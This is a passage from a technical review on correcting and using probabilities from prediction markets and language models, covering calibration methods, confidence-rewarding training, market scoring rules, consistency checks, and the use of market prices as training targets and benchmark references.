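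Later methods changed the blank input but kept the form of the correction. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that with two labels, several of them reduce to comparing a model's log odds with a reference point. They are therefore intercept corrections, whether the reference point comes from blank inputs, random words typical of the subject, or the average over a batch of test questions.

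A blank input can also favor one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of tasks that ask whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model leans toward saying that one follows from the other. Using the batch average avoids this problem, but if 90% of the reviews really are positive, the method treats part of that majority as bias.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that contextual calibration assumes a model should give every label equal probability when the input is blank. For forecasts, that assumption can make the correction go in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of questions of some kind resolve to yes, and a model gives 30% when the details are left blank. Its forecasts need an intercept of −1.35, which would bring the 30% down to 10%. Contextual calibration would instead add 0.85, which would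 bring the 30% up to 50% and raise every other forecast too.

### A contract with a known answer

The market equivalent of a blank is a contract whose outcome everyone knows, such as one that pays if two plus two equals five by the end of next year. Its price would reflect only the cost of tying up money and the risk that the exchange fails or settles the contract wrongly. The contract on the Second Coming was nearly a blank, but side bets can easily move the price of a single contract.

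Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, built a better baseline from many Polymarket contracts. They selected markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days and didn't later reverse sharply. For each length of time before settlement, they took the prices closest to a dollar, assuming that these reflected the least doubt about the outcome. If such prices are around 96 cents a year before settlement, a certain dollar in a year is worth 96 cents, an annual return of 4.2%. The average return was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%, depending on how close to the highest prices they set the cutoff.

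The correction divides a contract's price by today's value of a dollar sure to be paid on the same date. If that dollar is worth 96 cents, a 90-cent contract with a year to wait becomes 0.90/0.96, or 94%. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between payout rates and prices grew by about 1.7 percentage points per 100 days of waiting. The correction removed between 48% and 88% of this growth, and it worked about as well when the discount came from other events. For waits over 180 days, it lowered the Brier score only slightly, from .1070 to .1063.

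The way Gebele and Matthes selected markets probably inflates the gap. Dropping contracts that later reversed removes many of the near-certain outcomes that failed to happen, and a longer wait leaves more time for a reversal. They also acknowledge that any doubt remaining in the selected prices counts as part of the discount. The 6.9% return comes from the sample that drops the most contracts, so it may partly reflect real uncertainty.

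The division also can't be right for both sides of a contract. At 50 cents each, Yes and No would both become 52.1%, which adds up to more than 100%. Holders can normally exchange a Yes and a No for a dollar without waiting, so the pair is worth a dollar today. A 52.1% chance of No is a 47.9% chance of Yes, so the two results are the ends of the no-trade range described earlier. A blank contract measures the width of that range, but not where the true probability lies within it. The correction is most useful for near-certain outcomes, where the buyer of the expensive side bears almost all of the cost.

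A blank also has to follow the same rules as the contract it corrects. In some Polymarket events with several possible winners, a trader who holds No on all but one can convert most of the position into cash early. Gebele and Matthes calculate that this divides the discount by the number of No contracts in the position. With five outcomes and a future dollar worth 96 cents today, the near-certain No contracts should trade at about 99 cents. As predicted, actual discounts were smaller in events with more outcomes.

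Neither kind of blank can measure a distortion specific to a question's subject. An empty prompt can't show that a model is overconfident about medicine but not about history. Traders don't disagree about arithmetic or buy contracts on it as insurance, so the price of such a contract can't show the risk premium in a contract on a recession.

### Paying for truthful confidence

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions and state its confidence, giving it one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The points don't depend on the stated confidence, so training doesn't directly reward accurate confidence. A model that always states 99% gets the same score as one that gives the same answers but states its actual chance of being right.

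Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the point for a right answer:

reward = 1 if right (0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − 1 if right, 0 if wrong)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the average reward is:

p − [p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²] = p² − (q−p)²

For a given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, its chance of being right. That average is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. If it switched to an answer with a 40% chance of being right and stated 40%, it would average 0.16.

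The log score can't replace the Brier score here, although it is also proper. With a log penalty, an honest model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could score zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer would therefore score better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

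Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. The table compares their method, RLCR, with ordinary training, both on these questions and on six other sets.

| Source of confidence | ECE, training task | AUROC, training task | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
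| Stated by the base model | .53 | .54 | .40 | .54 |
| Stated after correctness reward | .37 | .50 | .46 | .50 |
| Stated after RLCR | .03 | .69 | .21 | .68 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | .07 | .66 | .24 | .58 |
| Token probability after correctness reward | .36 | .72 | .42 | .60 |

Accuracy on the training task was 63.0% with the correctness reward alone and 62.1% with RLCR, so calibration improved with little loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from .26 to .10. On familiar questions, token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (last row), and recalibrating those probabilities might have achieved much the same result with far less effort. RLCR has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, but its average error there of 21 points is too large to take its stated confidence at face value.

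One obstacle is that models start out stating very few different numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reward training can reinforce only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% is seldom rewarded for it, even when 30% would have earned more. When the researchers applied RLCR to Qwen3 8B, the ECE fell during training but the AUROC didn't improve.

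Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model before RLCR on examples with a wide range of confidence levels. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the share of correct attempts and its own result, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which average to 40% across all 50. CalibSFT uses equal numbers of responses for each target, and the model learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model lowered the ECE from .145 to .086 on mathematics and from .312 to .182 on other subjects. The AUROC rose in both cases.

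*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does not use stated confidence. During training, the model answers each question several times. Each right answer earns a bonus for agreeing with the other attempts, and each wrong answer earns one for disagreeing with them. This should make right answers cluster and wrong ones scatter, so that agreement indicates a right answer. Across four sets of questions, the method lowered a Llama model's average ECE to .108, compared with .163 for RLCR. For a Mistral model, however, another method based on stated confidence did about equally well.

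This bonus may not help with yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose the model answers yes in 70 out of 100 attempts and the event happens. Each yes matches about 70% of the other attempts, and each no differs from about 70%, so all 100 earn almost the same bonus. Only the reward for being right then distinguishes them, and it pushes the model toward always giving the more likely answer. The Brier term works the same way on yes-or-no questions as on any other, so it avoids this problem.

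### Markets that pay a log score

The economist Robin Hanson built a scoring rule into a market. In Hanson's design, a program called an automated market maker always offers to trade, and each trader moves its probabilities from old values to new ones. When the outcome is known, the trader receives:

profit = b × (log of new probability of what happened − log of old probability of what happened)

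The trader can't control the old probability, so maximizing profit means maximizing the log score of the new one. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states that a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade does best by moving the market to their true belief. The market's sponsor pays for this, but its loss is limited because each trader's old probability is the previous trader's new one, so the payments cancel except for the final score minus the starting score. With two outcomes that start at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × log 2.

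Traders don't have to think about scores, because the same market can sell ordinary shares that pay $1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) gives the formulas. If traders hold q_i shares in outcome i, the total they have paid is C, apart from a constant, and the price of a share is p_i:

C = b × log(exp(q_1/b) + exp(q_2/b) + …)

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / (exp(q_1/b) + exp(q_2/b) + …)

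The price formula is the softmax function that language models use, with shares sold in place of scores and b in place of the temperature. Taking its logarithm gives b × log p_i = q_i − C. A trader who buys shares pays the increase in C and receives the increase in q_i if outcome i happens. The trader's profit in that case is the increase in b × log p_i, as Hanson's rule requires.

If b is $100 and the market is at 50%, a trader who believes the chance is 70% buys 84.7 Yes shares for $51.08, which moves the price to 70 cents. The trader gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it doesn't, for an average profit of $8.23 at that 70% chance. Buying more shares until the price reached 90 cents would result in an average loss of about $7.

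*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) proves that this equivalence extends beyond the log score. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule corresponds to a market of this kind, and vice versa. The log score is safe in a market because traders can't choose the event that decides their score. It fails as a training penalty because a model can influence that event by choosing which answer to give.

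Hanson's rule guarantees a price even when few people trade, but it doesn't remove the distortions discussed earlier. A trader with only $20 could move the price in the example only as far as 59 cents. A trader who dislikes risk would stop below 70 cents, and a fruit grower who fears frost might push the price above that.

The market maker's prices also have a pricing kernel. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that Hanson's program behaves like a trader who thinks all outcomes are equally likely and has exponential utility, meaning that each loss of b dollars makes a further dollar e times as valuable. If the trader has sold q_i shares that pay in outcome i, it is q_i dollars poorer in that outcome, so a dollar there is worth exp(q_i/b). Multiplying the equal probabilities by these values and normalizing gives the softmax prices. The number of shares sold corresponds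 to the reward in language model training, and b corresponds to β.

### Models that bet

People often think harder about a number when they have to stake something on it. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested whether betting fictional money has this effect on language models. Three models predicted whether six others would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted, and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins at even odds, from a starting balance of a million.

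Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, which could be luck (p = .089). The stakes contained more information than the predictions alone.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

These stakes rank predictions usefully, but they aren't probabilities until someone compares them with outcomes, as the table does. The incentive can't explain the pattern. At even odds, a model would earn the most on average by staking the maximum on its surest predictions until its coins ran out, but the models spread their coins much more widely. Betting more when they were surer seems to have been a habit. Todasco also didn't ask the models for a plain probability, so the experiment can't show that stakes provide any information a percentage wouldn't.

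*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) presents a bet that rewards graded stakes. In older wagering schemes, forecasters should stake the maximum if they expect to beat the average and nothing otherwise. The new bet pays a model its stake w times its score advantage over a baseline set by the other models, minus a charge of c × w². If the model's expected advantage is A, its average payment is w × A − c × w², which is highest at w = A/(2c), so the best stake is proportional to the expected advantage. Stating a true probability is always optimal because the baseline doesn't depend on the model's own forecast.

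The researchers used the stakes as weights for combining several models' predictions, and the combinations did about as well as methods with central access to every model. These stakes still don't measure confidence, because a model that is 99% sure of something should stake nothing if all the others are equally sure.

### Contradictions between forecasts

Traders can profit from contradictory prices without knowing anything about the event. If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 52, buying both guarantees a profit of 3 cents. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from such arbitrage on Polymarket, within single markets and between related ones.

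Competition can remove these opportunities quickly. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) examined 75 million snapshots of the order books for 173 basketball games. They found only seven usable contradictions within a single market during play, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds. They found 290 contradictions between related markets, but three-quarters of these were limited to an average of about 15 shares.

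Nobody can take money from a language model this way, but researchers can calculate how much a trader would make if its forecasts were prices. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, with each question in a separate session. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. A trader could buy a third of a contract on each narrow range, sell a third of a contract on the combined range, and make 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

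The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for that model to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more consistent models were generally more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the contradictions ten times as large.

These checks require no outcomes, so they can test a forecast for 2040 today. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten of them and measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could extract from Hanson's market maker. Across forecasters, scores on some checks correlated at over .9 with the Brier score. But when the researchers corrected forecasts by making trades that removed the contradictions, the forecasts didn't become more accurate or pass other kinds of check more often.

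Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a result that seems to conflict with this. Replacing contradictory forecasts with the nearest consistent ones improves their Brier score in every possible outcome. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and, when asked separately, 70% to its not happening. The nearest consistent pair is 40% and 60%. If the event happens, the squared errors total .74 before the change and .72 after. But the error on the original question rises from .25 to .36. The proof covers the total error on all the questions, including those added only as a check, while Paleka and colleagues judged accuracy on the original ones.

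Consistency alone is also a poor goal for training, because a model that answers 50% to every question and its opposite is perfectly consistent. Dragonevskiy trained small models to make forecasts that no trader could exploit for a guaranteed profit, and half the runs ended with forecasts that were consistent but uninformative. Adding a term that rewards calibration prevented this.

Some contradictions come from learning to predict text. In Dragonevskiy's example, half of all authors assert a claim and the other half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts such text perfectly might give the claim a 70% probability when asked in one style and 30% when asked the same question in the other. If these probabilities were prices, a trader could buy at 30 cents and sell at 70. Training on more of the same text wouldn't remove the contradiction.

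Numbers can pass every consistency check and still contain the main distortions described in this section. Risk-neutral probabilities add up to one and allow no arbitrage, even when a contract on a recession with a 20% chance trades at 27 cents. Reward training likewise turns one consistent set of probabilities over possible answers into another. Consistency checks can find careless errors in both kinds of number, but they can't detect a multiplier that shifts related forecasts together.

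### Which methods carry over

The methods that transfer most easily between markets and language models estimate a number's error from outcomes, regardless of how the number was produced. Methods that correct for a particular cause of distortion transfer only where the cause is similar.

| Method | What it corrects | What it needs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the value of money | Risk premium, different for each event | Value of a dollar in each outcome | Markets to models in form only, with the reward and β |
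| Ross's recovery theorem | Risk premium | Prices in every state of the economy | No |
| Reading the base model | Effects of post-training | An open base model | No, markets have no equivalent |
| Dividing by the sum | Totals above or below one | A number for every outcome | Both ways |
| Power method and Shin's method | Margins that fall mostly on longshots | An overround | Markets to models for the power formula, but not its exponent |
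| Temperature scaling | Slope | Known answers or a trusted reference | Both ways |
| Logistic recalibration | Intercept and slope | Hundreds of independent outcomes | Both ways, if fitted again |
| Isotonic regression | Any error that keeps the order | Many more outcomes | Both ways, if fitted again |
| Extremizing | Averages too close to 50% | Forecasters with separate information | People to models, but weaker for similar models |
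| Mixing a price with a model's forecast | Missing information | Two forecasts with different errors | Uses both |
| Counting answers by meaning | Probability split between wordings | Many sampled answers | No |
| Reading a model's internal accuracy signal | Information missing from stated confidence | Activations and known answers | No |
| Blank question | Fixed preference for an answer | Answer probabilities and a neutral blank | Models to markets, as a blank contract |
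| Blank contract | Cost of waiting, for near-certain outcomes | Contracts with the same rules and dates | No, models don't wait for payouts |
| Interest on positions | Cost of waiting | An exchange willing to pay | No |
| Reward with a Brier term | No incentive to state confidence truthfully | Known answers during training | Human forecasting to models |
| Market scoring rule | Missing prices in thin markets | A sponsor to cover losses | Markets to models, if models trade |
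| Graded wagers | Wrong weights when combining forecasts | Outcomes and a suitable payment rule | Human forecasting to models |
| Consistency checks | Contradictions between forecasts | Logically related questions | Markets to models |

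## Market prices as training targets and benchmarks for models

Researchers train forecasting models to match market prices, score models against prices, and put prices in models' prompts. Prices are convenient because they are available long before the outcome. But a model trained to match prices also learns their biases, and a test that treats the price as the right answer gives a model a lower score for correcting them.

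### The cost in one case

By Le's estimates, political contracts at 70 cents pay out about 83% of the time in the weeks before they settle. Suppose one model has learned to repeat the price and another has learned the true frequency:

| Forecast | Squared gap from the price | Expected Brier score on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | .158 |
| 83% | .017 | .141 |

The better forecaster wins by .017 when scored on outcomes but loses by the same amount when scored against the price. More training data wouldn't help a model that learns from prices, because every such contract would have the same wrong number as its target.

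*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A model trained on those prices would presumably learn the same bias.

### Training small models on Polymarket prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used prices as stand-ins for true probabilities, which nobody can observe. The thesis took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and gave each one, with a short news summary, to Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A model made 16 forecasts per question, and training reinforced those that scored better than the rest. With q for the price and f for the forecast, the score was:

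score = −q × log f − (1−q) × log(1−f)

A forecast's log score can use the market price in place of the outcome, and a lower score is better. At a price of 70 cents, a forecast of 70% scores 0.61 and a forecast of 83% scores 0.66.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | |

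The table shows that the small models had become better at predicting Polymarket prices than Claude, which had not been trained to predict them. This does not establish Levy's conclusion that the small models had become better forecasters than Claude, because nobody compared the forecasts with what happened.

Levy chose market prices over outcomes as training targets because of an experiment with school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded according to how close it came to the answer. For another, Levy treated the answer as the percentage chance of a yes, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for matching the draw. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% of answers right and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the right format got about 67.5%, so the random draws seem to have been worse than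 no feedback on the answers.

That is good evidence that single outcomes are a noisy way to train a small model. It is weaker evidence for training on prices, because the first model learned from the correct number, and a price can be 13 points off.

Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions, and they ended up answering 50% every time. But those models used different questions and looked up their own information on Wikipedia, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the models trained on prices. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says other researchers have since found a step in the training algorithm that harms calibration, which weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. Training on outcomes can still work. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that Benjamin Turtel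 and colleagues trained on the outcomes of Polymarket questions. Its Brier score improved from .214 to .197, level with OpenAI's o1.

### Bias against noise

*Advancing Event Forecasting* gives the example of a December 2023 question about whether SpaceX would fly a spacecraft to orbit and back by June 2024. The flight succeeded in March. Training a model to answer 100% would teach it that the evidence in December justified certainty, whereas the market price in December was at least an estimate of the chance given that evidence. With many similar questions, training on the events that didn't happen would move the model's forecasts back toward the true frequency, but there may not be many.

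The trade-off can be written down. Let p be the true probability and f the forecast. If the target is off by a fixed bias on average and also varies at random around that average, then:

expected squared gap = (f − p − bias)² + variance of the target

As an estimate of an event's probability p, the outcome is unbiased but has a large variance, p(1−p). A market price has a much smaller variance but some bias. If that bias is zero, the best forecast is p whether the target is the outcome or the price, and the price gives a less noisy comparison of forecasts. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves a result of this kind for a broad class of scores.

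Suppose a model treats n similar questions alike. The average of their outcomes has a variance of p(1−p)/n, while the bias of the price stays the same as n grows. The table shows how many independent outcomes it takes for their average to be as accurate as the price.

| Price | True frequency | Squared bias of the price | Variance of one outcome | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 83% | .0169 | .141 | About 8 |
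| 70 cents | 71% | .0001 | .206 | About 2,100 |
| 5 cents | 3% | .0004 | .029 | About 73 |

The price is clearly the better target in the middle row, which is close to the average for Kalshi. For political favorites, outcomes become the better target after about eight independent events. Eight contracts on the same election would not be enough, because they are not independent.

With eight outcomes in the political case, a target halfway between the price and the outcome has about half the expected squared error of either one alone. Another option is to correct the price before training on it. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) recounts that Jens Witkowski and colleagues showed in 2017 that scoring people against a stand-in for the outcome works if the stand-in is unbiased. They recommended using the extremized average of everyone's forecasts as the stand-in. The equivalent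 here is to apply the political slope and train on 83% instead of 70%. This requires past outcomes to estimate the slope, but not an outcome for each new question.

Prices have another advantage when a model is learning to do research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that a final outcome reveals little about which search or reasoning step helped, while a market supplies a new target every time the price moves. The paper also warns that these intermediate targets can reflect thin trading and herding.

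### Scoring questions that haven't resolved

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket, Manifold (where people trade with play money) and Metaculus (where they submit probabilities instead of trading). According to a presentation by ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scores forecasts on such a question against the crowd's forecast until the question resolves, and against the outcome afterwards.

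This lets a leaderboard include new models quickly, but it can reverse their ranking. In the political case, the model that forecasts 83% scores .017 worse than the one that copies the price until the election, then .017 better on average once the results are in. One question in the September 2025 round was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, so the first stage can last for years.

### The price as a rival forecaster

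A benchmark can also score both the model and the market price against actual outcomes and report the difference. This doesn't penalize a model for correcting a bias in the price.

Subtracting the market price's score from each model's score doesn't change the models' ranking if they all answer the same questions, because it changes every score by the same amount. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The subtraction still shows which models beat the price and helps compare models that answered different questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compared models only with the base rate, so it can't show whether their forecasts contained information that traders didn't have.

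Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared language models' forecasts with market prices in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live Kalshi markets. They rescaled the Yes and No prices to sum to one and called the result the market's implied probability. The table covers 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. The last column shows the average payout per simulated $1 bet, so a value below 1 is a loss.

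| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .184 | .042 | .943 |
| Market price | .187 | .069 | .899 |
| Grok 4 | .189 | .043 | .864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .194 | .041 | .909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .197 | .067 | .883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .219 | .060 | .805 |

If a market price is biased, a model can beat it without having the genuine advantage over the human consensus that Yang and colleagues infer from outperforming the market baseline. Someone who knew nothing about any candidate could beat political prices by applying Le's slope to them. All five models were better calibrated than the price, so GPT-5's small lead in Brier score, which is within the margin of error, could come from better calibration rather than better information. A fairer test would compare models with prices recalibrated on earlier events.

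Even the uncorrected price is hard for models to beat. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past markets step by step. Research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models it tested, but every model still did worse than the historical prices.

### What models do with a price in the prompt

In its main tournament, ForecastBench gives models the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. It was also the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

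People can exploit the same weakness. Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the community's forecast would have won one of its tournaments and about 15% of the prize money. Since November 2021, Metaculus has hidden the community's forecast for a period after each question opens.

Most models would have scored higher on ForecastBench by copying the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts from the benchmark using its index, on which a perfect score is 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

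Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did reliably better. This comparison favors the market because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompts. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price.

These results complicate the argument over whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that it has. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replies in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024. On market questions, the superforecasters saw the market price, as the models did, so both are graded partly on a number they were given.

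A model can score well by copying the market price and still be useless to someone who already has the price. To measure what models add, Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price, then added the model's forecast and recorded how much the log score improved. Across 25 rounds, the improvement was about .001, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to 70.07%. Adding superforecasters' forecasts instead improved the score by about .09, equivalent to a rise from 70% to nearly 77%, but that figure comes from one round.

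Putting the market price in the prompt didn't reduce what the models added to it, because they added almost nothing even without seeing it. This result mostly concerns models without elaborate research tools. Systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more, and Alur and colleagues improved on the price by combining it with their system's forecasts.

Kim and colleagues' study of words on earnings calls shows where a model's changes to the market price might help. GPT-5.1's revised forecast fell on the opposite side of 50% from the price in 70 cases. When the price was between 50 and 70 cents, the revision was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 cases. At all other prices, it was closer in only 6 of 32. The first result could easily be luck, but the second is fairly clear evidence against letting a model overrule the market when the price is outside that range.

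### Simulated profits

Prophet Arena's simulated trader spends $1 on every contract. It buys Yes if the model's probability is higher than the price implies, and No if it is lower. The size of the gap doesn't affect the bet, so at a price of 70 cents, forecasts of 71% and 99% both lead to the same $1 bet on Yes.

A more accurate forecast can therefore be less profitable. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 60% chance and a price of 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90% (.26 against .33), but a trader who follows it buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average. A trader who follows the 90% forecast buys Yes and gains 10 cents per contract on average.

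The simulation also assumes that anyone can buy at the implied probability. In the Kalshi order book described at the start, Yes costs 74 cents and No costs 29, for a total of $1.03. Rescaling the two prices to sum to $1 puts Yes at 71.8 cents. If the true chance is 73% and a model predicts it correctly, the simulated trader gains an average of 1.2 cents per contract. A real trader pays 74 cents and loses an average of 1 cent, or 2.3 cents after Kalshi's 2023 fee. Yang and colleagues attribute the excess over $1 to transaction fees, but the spread produces it even without fees.

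Every model in the Prophet Arena table loses money even before these costs, so including them would deepen the losses. The costs matter more for studies that report profits. *Advancing Event Forecasting* cites a Polymarket trading simulation that placed bets when a model's forecast differed from the price, and reports that o1 and the model trained by Turtel and colleagues could make a profit this way. If the forecast and the price typically differed by a few cents, the spread could cancel out most of the gain.

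A trading profit may not come from forecasting, even if it remains after costs. A trader who bought every favorite would benefit from the favorite–longshot bias without forecasting anything. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasts fixed and changed only which bets to make, their size and how to limit risk. Trading results improved materially, though the sample was modest. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has models trade real money on live markets, so its results include trading costs, but they still reflect both forecasting and betting strategy.

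Luck is also a larger problem for profits than for Brier scores. A dollar bet at 50 cents either doubles or is lost, so the average return on 1,600 independent bets has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A true edge of 5% would be only two standard errors above zero. For the same number of bets at 5 cents, where a winning dollar returns $20, the standard error is about 11 points.
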